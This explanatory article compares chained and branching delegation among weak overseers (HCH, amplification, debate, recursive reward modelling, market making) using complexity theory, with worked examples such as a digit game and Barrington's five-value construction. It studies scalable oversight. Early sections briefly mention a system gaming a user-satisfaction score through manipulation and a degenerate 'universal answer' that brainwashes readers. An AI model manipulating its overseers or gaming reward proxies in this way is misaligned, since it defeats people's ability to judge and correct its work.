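# Chained and branching delegation to weaker overseers: which problems each can supervise

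## What does it mean to delegate oversight in a chain or in a tree?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. Developers train models by rewarding good behaviour, but for some tasks nobody can tell good behaviour from bad by looking at it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. It calls such tasks "beyond human scale" because one person can neither do the work nor take in enough of it to judge how well a system is doing it. Developers could wait for results, but economic growth takes years to show. A faster measure, such as a user satisfaction score, rewards a system for raising the score by any means, including manipulation.

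An overseer, meaning a person or trusted model with limited time, can split up a check by handing part of the question to another overseer of the same modest ability, who may hand on part of that. In a delegation chain, each overseer puts at most one sub-question to one further overseer. In a delegation tree, an overseer may put two or more, and each of those may be split again. Either way, a group of weak overseers can settle questions that none of them could settle alone, but chains and trees differ in which questions they can settle and how much work that takes. We can work out these differences using computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory they take.

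The UK's AI Security Institute wants theorists to find out when schemes of this kind have good equilibria, when they are provably impossible and how large their errors can be. Its *Computational Complexity Theory* lists the open problems. Theory is especially important here because there is little practical experience to learn from. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier AI lab using such oversight protocols in production.

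### Many workers with fifteen minutes each

*Factored Cognition*, by the research organisation Ought, illustrates the basic idea with a person who has fifteen minutes and a computer. The person can answer many questions, but not one about a field of physics they have never heard of. The person then gets 100 assistants, each a copy of the person with the same fifteen minutes, who work so fast that their answers arrive at once. Each assistant also gets 100 such assistants. These two rounds give the first person 10,100 helpers, and Ought asks which tasks would remain out of reach if the rounds continued.

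The copies need not form a tree. In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, the simplest way to go beyond a single worker is "iteration", which calls short-lived workers one after another. Each receives the original task, the number of calls remaining and the partial answer so far. With H for a worker and x for the task, three calls look like this:

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

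The innermost worker goes first, with nothing to build on, and the outermost gives the final answer. Together, the workers can follow a very long line of thought, but their notes are limited to what each worker can read and write within the fifteen minutes.

"Recursion" lets every worker call other workers, who can do the same. Ought's example is multiplying 351 by 5019. A worker could ask one helper for 300 × 5019 and another for 51 × 5019, then add the results. Neither helper needs to know what the sum is for.

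If a worker's time limit kept running while helpers worked, the whole tree would have to finish within the first worker's fifteen minutes, and delegation would gain nothing. The theory therefore assumes that answers come back instantly. With real people, Ought preferred to bring in a new worker after each sub-question, who continues from the previous worker's notes, so a short chain of people fills the role of a single branching overseer.

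### Amplification, HCH and linear HCH

Nobody could employ a tree of people this size, but amplification trains a model to imitate one. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, an expert H receives a question Q and asks the current model X a sub-question that would help answer it. After k such exchanges, H writes an answer to Q, and X learns to give that answer directly. At first X answers at random, so H does all the work. Once X has learned to answer simple questions, H can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, and H working with several copies of X stays slightly more capable than X alone. If the learning were perfect, each round of training would add one level to the tree that X imitates. Training runs only the top step of the tree, and the resulting model need not reason in a tree.

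Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links. Amplification learned the tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with a model trained on the true answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program split the questions, so the experiments give no evidence on whether people can break up interesting real tasks, as the researchers acknowledged.

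*Humans Consulting HCH* (Paul Christiano, 2018) describes the ideal that amplification aims at. A man named Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as he would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH is a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH".

Readers of the post asked where the delegation ends. If Hugh always passes the question on unchanged, it never ends and no one does any work. A commenter, Vaniver, replied that Hugh can answer easy questions himself and split only the hard ones. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see that three lemmas would prove it and ask for a proof of each separately. The copy working on the first lemma might need three smaller ones, and one of those might have a proof short enough to write down. Thousands of copies in different branches could each end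 up proving the same lemma.

For the delegation to stop, every sub-question has to be smaller than its parent in some definite sense. Otherwise, more than one system fits the definition, including a machine that always returns one "universal answer" that brainwashes every reader into repeating it. paulfchristiano conceded that ruling out bad solutions like this would take separate work.

Estimates of what such a tree could do are guesses. One commenter proposed a tree with ten levels, ten questions per person and one day each. That comes to about 1.1 billion person-days of work, compared with ten for a chain of ten levels. Christiano guessed that the tree was roughly enough to get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least with some help in passing large documents around, and added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter answered that a day is too short even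 to become fluent in calculus.

The usual HCH is a tree, because its definition doesn't limit Hugh to a single question. Some forum readers took it for a chain, since it is described as Hugh consulting a copy who consults a copy. Forum discussions call the version limited to one question "linear HCH", and amplification approximates it if the expert may ask only one sub-agent one question. Some problems fit a chain easily. The factorial of 5 is 5 times the factorial of 4, so each overseer asks for the next factorial down and multiplies. "Should I get laser eye surgery?" fits badly, because the natural way to start is to ask separately about the risks, the cost and the alternatives.

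HCH also has weak and strong forms, and both are trees. In weak HCH, the copies exchange ordinary text. In strong HCH, a message may also contain pointers, which are references to text of any length that the reader can open piece by piece. Ought observed that without pointers, no worker could even hand over a list of a million items for sorting.

### The overseer as a bounded computer

To prove anything about these arrangements, theorists model the person as an algorithm. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) modelled the human as an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm that takes a statement and returns one bit, true or false. Polynomial time means that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. For an input of length 1,000, n² is a million, whereas 2ⁿ has 302 digits. The overseer in this model is a polynomial-time algorithm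 that can also ask others questions, and waiting for the answers uses none of its time.

Irving and colleagues called their own complexity results analogies only. Complexity classes describe how effort grows with the size of the input, but people have limited time. In a discussion under Evan Hubinger's 2020 post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, one critic pointed out that a person can solve a small logic puzzle of a kind that becomes intractable at large sizes, but cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, which counts as an easy problem in theory. The analogy is still useful for comparing arrangements, because each starts from the same overseer.

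Four quantities then vary.

Delegation forms a chain if the number of sub-questions per overseer, k, is 1, and a tree if k is 2 or more. An overseer with several sub-questions may write them all in advance or wait for the answer to one before writing the next.

The depth d is the number of overseers on the longest path from the first question to one that an overseer answers directly. A chain of depth d contains d overseers. A full tree, in which each overseer above the last level delegates k sub-questions, contains (kᵈ − 1)/(k − 1) overseers, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ when k = 2 and d = 100.

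Message size is the number of bits one overseer can pass to another. It cannot exceed what an overseer has time to read and write, so with ordinary text it is also polynomial. A message with pointers can refer to more material than that, but each overseer can still look at only as much of it as time allows.

Last, delegation schemes differ in who chooses which sub-question an overseer examines. In amplification, the overseer chooses the sub-questions and gets an answer to each. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. Each model chooses which part of the other's argument to challenge, and gains by finding the weak spot. Irving and colleagues illustrated the difference with choosing a holiday. If the judge can compare two destinations, the debate takes two steps: one model names a place, and the other names a better one if there is one. A tree that finds the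 best place by comparing pairs needs about ten rounds for 1,000 destinations.

### Four classes of problem, and what it means to reach one

Complexity theory mostly studies yes-or-no problems. A complexity class is a collection of such problems that can be solved with some fixed kind of resource.

P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. One example is checking whether a railway timetable allows a trip from Leeds to Vienna with at most three changes. An overseer working alone can handle exactly the problems in P.

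NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. One example is whether a school can fit its exams into ten sessions so that no pupil has two at once. Finding such a timetable may be hard, but anyone can check a finished one. In the scheme of Irving and colleagues, overseers can supervise problems in NP, rather than only those in P, if they judge a model's answers instead of producing answers themselves.

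PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example comes from the game in which players take turns naming a city that begins with the last letter of the previous one, with no repeats. The problem is to decide whether the first player can always win, given a fixed list of cities. The number of possible games is enormous, but no game can have more moves than there are cities on the list, so an algorithm can try the games one at a time using little memory. TQBF, the standard hardest problem in PSPACE, has the same structure. It is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of the form "there exists a such that for all b there exists c..." is true, which amounts to deciding whether one player has a move that works against every reply.

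EXP contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, where the number of steps may grow like 2 to the power of some polynomial in n. Chess on an n-by-n board is in EXP if no rule caps the length of the game. A game can then last so long that a record of it would not fit in polynomial memory.

Each class contains the one before it. PSPACE lies inside EXP because a memory of s bits has only 2ˢ possible states, and a computation that halts cannot repeat a state. EXP is strictly larger than P, but it is still unknown whether P equals NP.

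An oracle is a black box that answers each question in one step. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the machine that queries the oracle represents a plan or set of instructions in plain language, and each query represents asking a human to judge one particular question. For example, a clerk might follow a hiring procedure and occasionally call a manager to ask, "Is this reference convincing?" *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses the same set-up, and the aim in both papers is to solve many problems with few queries. An oracle can also represent a system stronger than the overseer.

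A circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which combines a few bits into one. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which measures how long the computation takes when gates can run in parallel. For example, a knockout tournament with eight players has seven matches, but they fit into three rounds, so its depth is three. If the winner of each match instead stays on to play the next challenger, the seven matches have to be played one after another, so the depth is seven.

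Optimal play is the assumption that trained models reach the best possible score in the game or loss that the overseer sets, though no real training run guarantees this. In amplification, it means that the model answers every question exactly as an overseer would with that same model's help.

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* defines what it means for a scheme to "access", or reach, a complexity class. For every problem in the class, the overseer must have a polynomial-time strategy such that any model that is optimal under that strategy answers every instance correctly. The strategy may differ from problem to problem. The overseer need not be able to confirm a particular answer, because the trust rests on knowing that the model is optimal. A proof that a scheme reaches a class gives a lower bound on its power, which a later proof may raise. For example, Hubinger first showed that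 weak HCH reaches PSPACE, using one sub-question per overseer, and within weeks showed in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* that it reaches EXP, using several.

### A three-move game, settled both ways

Ann and Ben write a three-digit number together. Ann writes the first digit, Ben the second and Ann the third, and each digit must be 1 or 9. Ann wins if the number is prime. Suppose an overseer must decide whether Ann can force a win, but only has time to test whether one number is prime or to combine two verdicts.

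In the tree, the first overseer asks one overseer whether Ann wins after opening with 1 and another whether she wins after opening with 9. Each of them asks about Ben's two replies, and the overseers below them ask about Ann's two final digits. At the bottom, eight overseers each test one number. Each overseer above them combines the two answers it receives and passes its verdict up. Ann wins if at least one answer is yes when it is her move, but only if both are yes when it is Ben's.

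If Ann opens with 1, Ben can win by replying with 1, because Ann can then make only 111, which is 3 × 37, or 119, which is 7 × 17. If she opens with 9, she can win by answering Ben's 1 with 911 or his 9 with 991, both of which are prime. The tree used fifteen overseers at a depth of four. Each question was at most three digits long, and each answer was a single bit.

In the chain, each overseer tests one number and then asks one successor to finish the job from notes. The notes give the next number and the verdicts that still matter. "Won" and "lost" are from Ann's point of view, so "11 lost" means that Ann cannot win once the first two digits are 1 and 1.

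| Overseer | Number | Prime? | Notes for the next overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | no | next 119; 111 lost |
| 2 | 119 | no | next 191; 11 lost |
| 3 | 191 | yes | next 199; 11 lost, 191 won |
| 4 | 199 | yes | next 911; 1 lost |
| 5 | 911 | yes | next 919; 1 lost, 911 won |
| 6 | 919 | yes | next 991; 1 lost, 91 won |
| 7 | 991 | yes | next 999; 1 lost, 91 won, 991 won |
| 8 | 999 | no | none: Ann wins by opening with 9 |

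The fourth overseer's step shows how the notes stay short. Ann wins after 1 and 9, but the notes record that she loses after 1 and 1, so Ben would never play the 9. The overseer can therefore replace everything about the first half of the game with "1 lost". Once the eighth overseer has the answer, the others pass it back along the line unchanged.

The chain needed only eight overseers, but all eight are on one path, so its depth is eight, while the tree's is four. For a game of n moves with two options at each move, the tree has depth n + 1 and the chain has depth 2ⁿ. At forty moves, the tree's depth is 41 and the chain's is about 1.1 trillion. The notes grow much more slowly than the chain's depth, and even in the forty-move game, no overseer in the chain has to read more than one line of play and forty verdicts.

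## What can a chain supervise, and what does branching add?

A tree of depth 41 and a chain of about 1.1 trillion overseers can settle the same forty-move game. Many other problems have a similar tradeoff between chains and trees, and complexity theory makes it precise. If every overseer works in polynomial time and overseers exchange ordinary text of polynomial size, the problems they can settle depend on the depth and on whether an overseer may ask more than one sub-question.

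| Depth | Chain | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | P | PSPACE |
| Exponential | PSPACE | EXP |

Each entry needs two proofs. The first gives instructions that let the overseers settle every problem in a class. The second shows that they can settle nothing outside it, by describing how one ordinary computer could do all their work within the time or memory limits that define the class.

The limits on time and message size are polynomials in n, the length of the original question, and they apply to overseers at every depth. If each overseer could instead square the length of the message it received, a ten-character question would lead to a message of 10¹⁰²⁴ characters after ten handovers.

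All overseers also follow the same fixed instructions, so a repeated question always gets the same answer. If a question came up again further down the same path, the delegation would loop forever. Messages of up to m bits allow fewer than 2ᵐ⁺¹ different questions, so no path that ends can be longer than that. Overseers can't use more than exponential depth, so the lower row of the table also covers overseers with no depth limit.

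### Polynomial depth

A polynomially deep chain can settle every problem in P, because the first overseer can do that without asking anyone. It can settle nothing else, because one computer can replay the whole chain in polynomial time. The computer does each overseer's work up to the point where that overseer asks a question, saves the unfinished work, and moves on to the next overseer. The last overseer answers directly, and the computer then finishes the saved work in reverse order. If there are n overseers and each takes n² steps, the replay takes about n³ steps.

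Such a chain can be very useful when the overseers are people, since a hundred overseers with a day each can do a hundred days' work. Complexity classes don't reflect this gain because they ignore polynomial factors.

A tree of the same depth can solve TQBF. Take the formula "there is an a such that for every b, a equals b", where a and b can each be true or false. The first overseer asks one colleague whether the rest of the formula holds when a is true and another whether it holds when a is false, and needs at least one yes. Each colleague asks about both values of b and needs two yeses. The overseers at the bottom know both values and only have to compare them.

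The answer is no, because b can always differ from a. If we change the formula to "for every b there is an a such that a equals b", the four comparisons at the bottom stay the same, but the overseers above combine them differently and the answer becomes yes. A formula with n variables needs a tree of depth n + 1, and each question consists of the formula and the values chosen so far.

An overseer can rewrite any problem in PSPACE as a formula of this kind in polynomial time, so the tree can settle every such problem. The rewriting uses a halving trick, which overseers can also use directly. Suppose a computer has s bits of memory, and the question is whether it gets from memory state A to memory state B within 2ᵏ steps. It does exactly when, for some state C, it gets from A to C within 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps and from C to B within another 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps.

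There are 2ˢ candidates for C, too many for one overseer to ask about, so the overseers fix C one bit at a time, each asking about both values of the next bit. After s levels C is complete, and the next overseer asks about the two halves of the run. A computer with 100 bits of memory can run for about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps before it has to repeat a state. Halving a run of that length a hundred times, with about a hundred levels for each halving, makes a tree only about 10,000 levels deep.

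The tree cannot supervise problems outside PSPACE, because one computer can simulate the whole tree in polynomial memory. It simulates the first overseer until that overseer asks a question, saves that overseer's notes, and then simulates the overseer below. Once it has an answer, it erases everything else about the lower overseer and resumes the one above. At any moment it stores only the overseers on a single path from the top, so for a tree of depth 100 it never stores more than 100 overseers, however many the tree contains. The simulation takes exponential time, which PSPACE allows.

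### A long chain passes on the whole computation

Hubinger's first proof for weak HCH, in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, uses a chain to run a Turing machine. A Turing machine is a very simple model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells with one symbol in each, a head that sits over one cell, and a state from a short fixed list. At each step, the machine looks up the current state and the symbol under the head in a table of rules, which gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction the head moves. A Turing machine can do anything that an ordinary computer can, and takes at most polynomially longer.

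The machine below decides whether a tape contains an even number of 1s. It crosses out each symbol as it goes and switches state whenever it reads a 1. Bold type marks the cell under the head.

| Step | State | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | even | **1** | 0 | 1 | blank |
| 1 | odd | x | **0** | 1 | blank |
| 2 | odd | x | x | **1** | blank |
| 3 | even | x | x | x | **blank** |

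At the next step, the machine finds a blank while in the state "even", halts and accepts.

In Hubinger's construction, the first overseer copies out the problem and writes down row 0. Every later overseer receives a row and applies one rule. If the machine halts at that step, the overseer reports the verdict. Otherwise, the overseer writes out the next row, asks the model about it and copies back the model's answer. Each overseer asks only one sub-question.

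This takes polynomial time because a problem in PSPACE needs only polynomially many cells, so a row is short enough to copy. Induction on the number of steps left shows that an optimal model's answers are correct. When one step is left, the overseer can see the verdict. When more are left, the overseer asks about a row one step closer to the end, which the model answers correctly by assumption, so its answer to the original question is also correct.

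The chain may be exponentially long, since a machine with little memory can still run for a very long time. Each message must hold the machine's entire memory, so this method doesn't work for chains with very small messages.

Hubinger's overseers return each answer unchanged, but they could also work on it before passing it up. A chain that did this might seem able to supervise more problems. A computer that simulated it by saving every overseer's unfinished work would need exponential memory.

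The computer does not have to save them, though, because it can recompute them. Each overseer in a chain asks its only question before it has heard any answer, so that question depends only on the question the overseer received. The computer can therefore find the 500th question by playing the first 499 overseers in order and keeping only the latest question. It first plays the chain to the end to get the last overseer's answer. Then it starts again from the beginning, works forward to the second-to-last overseer, and gives that overseer the answer so that it can finish. It repeats this for each earlier overseer, back to the first.

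The computer stores only one overseer's work, one answer and a counter at a time. For a chain of a million overseers, it has to simulate an overseer about 500 billion times instead of a million, but the memory it needs stays polynomial. So long chains can supervise exactly the problems in PSPACE, and no strategy limited to ordinary text and one sub-question per overseer can supervise more than Hubinger's first strategy.

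### A deep tree asks about one cell at a time

The same shortcut fails for a tree. The computer can identify an overseer in a chain of a million with a 20-bit number, but it needs a list of left and right turns almost a million bits long to identify one at the bottom of a tree a million levels deep. When the depth is exponential, even this list does not fit into polynomial memory.

A problem in EXP may need exponentially many cells of tape, so a whole row may no longer fit in a message. Hubinger's second proof therefore has overseers ask about single cells. They ask either "What are the state and the symbol under the head at step i?" or "At step i, what symbol is j cells to the right of the head?", where a negative j means cells to the left. Both questions are short even when i and j are very large. A trillion, for example, takes only 13 digits to write.

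Suppose an overseer has to find the state and the symbol under the head at step 3 in the example above. The overseer asks three questions about step 2:

- What are the state and the symbol under the head? (odd, 1)
- What is one cell to the left? (x)
- What is one cell to the right? (blank)

When the machine is in state "odd" and reads a 1, it writes an x, moves right and switches to "even". The head is then over what was the right-hand neighbour, so the answer is "even, blank".

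For a question about a cell away from the head, the overseer first asks for the state and symbol under the head one step earlier, which shows how the head moved. Suppose the question concerns the cell two to the left of the head at step 3, and the head has just moved right. At step 2 the same cell was one to the left of the head, so the overseer asks about the cell in that position. If the head has just left the cell, the overseer can work out its new symbol from the rule. At step 0, everyone can read the answer from the original problem.

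The first overseer only has to calculate a number of steps by which the machine is certain to have halted, and ask for the state at that step. This works because a machine that has halted stays in its final state. Each overseer asks at most three questions, but the tree may be exponentially deep.

A commenter under Hubinger's first post sketched much the same proof, using questions about the symbols at fixed positions on the tape. Another commenter found such proofs less compelling than the original proof for debate, because nobody expects these schemes to simulate Turing machines in practice. This is a fair complaint about the constructions, but exponentially deep trees also arise in more natural problems.

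In chess on an n-by-n board with no cap on the length of the game, "Can White force a win from this position within t moves?" is a short question even if t has hundreds of digits. To answer it, an overseer asks the same question about the position after each legal move, with t − 1 in place of t. The overseer answers yes if at least one reply is yes on White's turn, or if every reply is yes on Black's. No forced win needs more moves than there are positions, so exponential depth is enough. The kind of notes the chain used in the three-digit game would not fit in a message here.

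One computer can do the work of an exponentially deep tree in exponential time. It makes a table of every possible question, with all the answers blank at first, then goes down the table and simulates the overseer on each question, looking up any replies the overseer needs. It writes in the overseer's answer if all those replies are available and otherwise moves on to the next question. It repeats this until a pass adds no new answers. Every pass before that one fills in at least one answer, so a table of N questions needs at most about N passes, or N² attempts, which is still exponential when N is exponential.

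If messages have at most 20 bits, there are about 2.1 million possible questions, and the computer needs at most about 4.4 trillion attempts. In a full tree a million levels deep, with two questions per overseer, the number of overseers would have 301,030 digits. Nearly all of them would answer questions that other overseers also answer.

For amplification, the two rows of the table differ in training time. If each round of perfect training adds one level, the model reaches PSPACE after polynomially many rounds. Reaching EXP, the limit of the process, would take exponentially many.

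### Alternation

Hubinger proved only lower bounds, and the matching upper bounds for trees are much older. *Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) describes an imaginary machine that can split into several copies of itself at any step. Each copy runs to completion, then reports success or failure to its parent. A parent in an "existential" state succeeds if at least one copy does, while a parent in a "universal" state succeeds only if all of them do.

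Such a machine's running time is the length of its longest line of descent, which corresponds to the depth of a delegation tree. Its memory is the amount a single copy holds, which corresponds to message size. Chandra and colleagues proved that alternating machines with polynomial time solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, and that those with polynomial memory solve exactly the problems in EXP. They proved the PSPACE upper bound with the search along one path at a time, and the EXP upper bound with the table of all possible situations.

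Unlike a parent in this model, an overseer can receive long answers and use the first answer to decide what to ask next. An alternating machine can imitate this by checking whether a particular answer to a question is correct. It guesses every reply that the overseer would get, checks that these replies would lead the overseer to that answer, and has a separate copy check each reply. Wrong guesses fail one of the checks. The guessing makes the tree deeper by at most a polynomial factor, so the upper bounds also hold for overseers. Weak HCH therefore reaches EXP and nothing beyond it, provided every line of questions ends.

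The older proof that alternating machines reach EXP is also close to Hubinger's second proof. To check the symbol in a cell, the machine guesses the symbols in and around that cell one step earlier, and checks each guess in the same way. *Alternation*, by Chandra and colleagues, uses four earlier symbols, while University of Massachusetts lecture notes with the same title use three.

Chandra and colleagues summarised their result as a shift along the sequence of classes for logarithmic memory, polynomial time, polynomial memory and exponential time. Alternation moves each class up exactly one place. Branching does the same for overseers at polynomial and exponential depth.

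### With pointers, a long enough chain can do everything

A long chain that passes ordinary text stays within PSPACE because the machine's whole tape has to fit in a message. Hubinger removed this limit for strong HCH by using pointers. Each message contains the original problem, the machine's state, the symbol under the head, and pointers to two linked lists, one for the tape to the left of the head and one for the tape to the right. Each list entry holds a symbol and a pointer to the next entry. An overseer carrying out a step changes only the entries next to the head, however long the tape is.

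With this method, a chain can run any computation that eventually ends. It can therefore settle every decidable problem, meaning every problem for which some algorithm always finishes with the right answer. Branching adds no further problems, because an algorithm could carry out the work of any finite tree. Chandra and colleagues proved a similar result for their machines, which accept the same problems as ordinary ones when neither has a limit on time or memory.

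Branching still matters if the depth is limited. A polynomially deep chain with pointers does only polynomial work in total, so it stays within P, while a polynomially deep tree with pointers reaches EXP. To run 2ᵏ steps of a machine, an overseer asks one colleague to run the first half and gets back a pointer to the resulting tape. The overseer then gives that pointer to another colleague, who runs the second half. After k levels, each overseer has a single step to run, so forty levels are enough for about 1.1 trillion steps. The tree cannot go beyond EXP, because it contains at most exponentially many overseers and each does polynomial work.

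Each overseer in these constructions reads only a small piece of the tape, so the results depend on everything the pointers refer to being correct.

### Recursive reward modelling and market making

Overseers can also use weak helpers to rate a model's work, rather than to produce answers for it to imitate. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) proposed training a series of agents in which each helps the user to evaluate the next. Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading and judging whole novels would take the user too long, so other agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. The user has already trained these helpers the same way on these simpler tasks.

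Leike and colleagues compared training with no helpers to solving a problem in NP, in which an agent proposes a solution x and the user checks it. With one level of help, the problem takes the form "there is an x such that for every y...". For example, one agent might propose a plan, and a helper might reply with the worst flaw it can find. The plan is good if it survives every possible reply. Each further level of help adds another "there is" or "for every".

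In this comparison, a fixed number of levels corresponds to a fixed number of alternations, and so to one class in the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that starts with NP and lies inside PSPACE. Covering all of TQBF, and with it PSPACE, requires the number of levels to grow with the size of the problem.

Hubinger thought that this analysis understated what recursive reward modelling can do. Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the limit of the training as a tree in which, at each node, a human consults one model to train the next. In Hubinger's proof, the user works out an answer using the helper, then rewards the agent according to how close its answer is to the user's. The agent gets the highest reward by giving exactly the user's answer, which makes it the same as a model trained by amplification. Recursive reward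 modelling therefore reaches EXP too. The same argument works for approval-based amplification, in which the model learns to earn the overseer's approval instead of copying the overseer.

The proof is valid, but it requires Hubinger's user to produce the answer before giving any reward. This loses the main attraction of reward modelling, which is that judging an answer may be easier than producing one. The result also doesn't show whether the tree would have good aims, which the overview calls a very open question.

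In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger proposed training two models against each other. One predicts what a human will think about a question at the end of the procedure. The other produces arguments meant to move the human as far as possible from that prediction. Training converges when the first model predicts a view that no argument can shift.

To reach EXP, the human has to ignore all arguments except those of a fixed form. For the even-number machine, an acceptable argument would be "The state at step 3 is 'even', because the model predicts 'odd' and a 1 for step 2, and the rule for these gives 'even'." A full argument would also quote predictions for the neighbouring cells. The human can check the rule, and the quoted predictions replace answers from other overseers. If the prediction for step 3 is wrong but those for step 2 are right, the second model can give an argument that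 will change the human's mind. The predictions therefore have to be correct at every step, starting from step 0.

An argument in this scheme quotes several predictions, so it corresponds to an overseer in a tree. When pointers are available, each argument needs to quote only one prediction. The scheme then works like a chain and can supervise every decidable problem.

*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models, which trade claims at prices set by an automated market maker. Hubinger's results would carry over to such a market only if the traders responded solely to checkable arguments of the prescribed form. Those results, like the ones for HCH, also assume optimal play, which critics consider unrealistic.

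### Which gaps are proved?

The classes in the table would mean little if they were the same, but theorists have proved that P differs from EXP. To see why, consider a task whose input is the text of a program, n characters long. The task is to run the program on its own text for up to 2ⁿ steps and give the opposite of its answer, or yes if it has not answered by then. An algorithm can do this in exponential time. Suppose a polynomial-time program could do it too. If we pad its text with enough meaningless comments, it finishes within 2ⁿ steps when run on itself. Its answer would then have to be the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible.

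This is an instance of the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that algorithms can solve more problems given enough extra time. In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns defined classes of problems by running time. According to *Richard Stearns (1936-2026)* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), a paper by Stearns and F. C. Hennie still gives the tightest known separation between such classes.

Theorists generally believe that P differs from PSPACE and that PSPACE differs from EXP, but they have proved neither. Goldberg (2023) notes in *Computational Complexity* that PSPACE is strictly larger than the class of problems solvable in logarithmic memory, but that nobody knows whether either class equals P or NP, which lie between them.

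An exponentially deep tree can therefore certainly settle problems that a polynomially deep chain cannot. These include natural problems, such as the two-player games Chandra and colleagues cite, in which finding out who can force a win provably takes exponential time.

The benefit of branching is less certain when the depth stays the same. Branching extends what overseers can supervise from P to PSPACE at polynomial depth, and from PSPACE to EXP at exponential depth. Because P and EXP differ, at least one of these extensions must be a real gain, but nobody has yet proved which.

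Several major results in complexity theory from late 2026 leave these questions open. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October does not close the gaps, because the new algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT still takes far more than polynomial time. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) also points out that the algorithm does not extend to NP problems in general.

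In November, Anthropic proved that VP differs from VNP, settling the counterpart of the P versus NP question for circuits that only add and multiply. Such circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computers, and *VP ≠ VNP* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) explains that the proof does not provide a technique for separating the traditional classes.

A proof that P differs from NP would also show that P differs from PSPACE, since PSPACE contains NP. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026), Fortnow wrote that there are no good approaches to P versus NP and that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". One reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research within months, and doubted that anyone could be so sure. P versus PSPACE may be resolved first, because a proof that P differs from PSPACE would not have to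 settle whether P differs from NP.

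## How much must each overseer pass on for a chain to do a tree's work?

In Hubinger's long chain, each overseer passes on a computer's entire memory, and in the chain for the three-digit game, each passes on up to one verdict per move. But if a tree only combines yes-or-no answers, a chain can do the same work with each overseer passing on only one of five values, although the chain has to be far longer.

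Each overseer must also know the original question and its position in the chain. Neither depends on what earlier overseers found, so a fixed schedule could supply both. The five values are the only part of the message that passes on earlier overseers' results.

### A worker who cannot count

In 1983, Borodin, Dolev, Fich and Paul studied workers with a small fixed memory who follow a long list of instructions and look at one yes-or-no input at a time. They conjectured that such a worker would need an exponentially long list to find out whether most of the inputs are "yes". In *Bounded Width Branching Programs*, Barrington (1986) explained the intuition with a chimpanzee that sees black and white squares one at a time through a window and remembers a single symbol from a small vocabulary. The chimpanzee can't count, so it seems to have no better method than to check the squares against every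 possible pattern.

Barrington disproved the conjecture by showing that five symbols are enough, with a list of polynomial length. More generally, if a circuit of two-input AND and OR gates has depth d, a worker who remembers one of five values can find its output in at most 4ᵈ steps.

A delegation tree is a circuit of this kind if every overseer above the bottom level asks two questions and requires either both answers or at least one to be yes. A chain of overseers, one for each step, can replace the worker.

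### Four overseers for one AND

Suppose the answer is yes only if two facts, A and B, are both true. A chain can check A, write down the verdict, and then check B. If checking B itself takes a large tree, the chain has to keep the verdict on A while it works on B, and every further level adds another verdict to the notes. Barrington's method avoids this by never storing a verdict separately.

Four overseers pass along a number from 1 to 5, starting with 1. Each checks one fact. If it is false, the overseer passes the number on unchanged. If it is true, the overseer changes the number according to a fixed cycle. In the cycle 1→2→3→4→5→1, for example, 1 becomes 2 and 5 becomes 1. The last three columns give the number that each overseer passes on.

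| Overseer | Fact | Change if true | Both true | Only A true | Only B true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1→2→3→4→5→1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | B | 1→3→5→4→2→1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | A | 1→5→4→3→2→1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | B | 1→2→4→5→3→1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Overseer 3 uses the reverse of overseer 1's cycle, and overseer 4 uses the reverse of overseer 2's. If both facts are false, the number stays at 1. If only one is true, its two changes cancel and the number returns to 1. If both are true, the changes do not cancel and the number ends at 3. Mathematicians call this pattern of making two changes in turn and then undoing them in the same order a commutator.

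The four changes together turn 1 into 3, 3 into 2, 2 into 5, 5 into 4 and 4 into 1. This is again a cycle through all five numbers, so a block of four overseers can replace a single overseer in a larger chain. Suppose A stands for "C and D". Overseer 1 then has to apply the cycle 1→2→3→4→5→1 exactly when C and D are both true. A block of four overseers who check C and D applies 1→3→2→5→4→1 instead. If they swap 2 with 3 and 4 with 5 throughout their instructions, they apply the right cycle. Renaming the numbers this way can produce any cycle through all five, including the reversed ones, and takes no extra steps.

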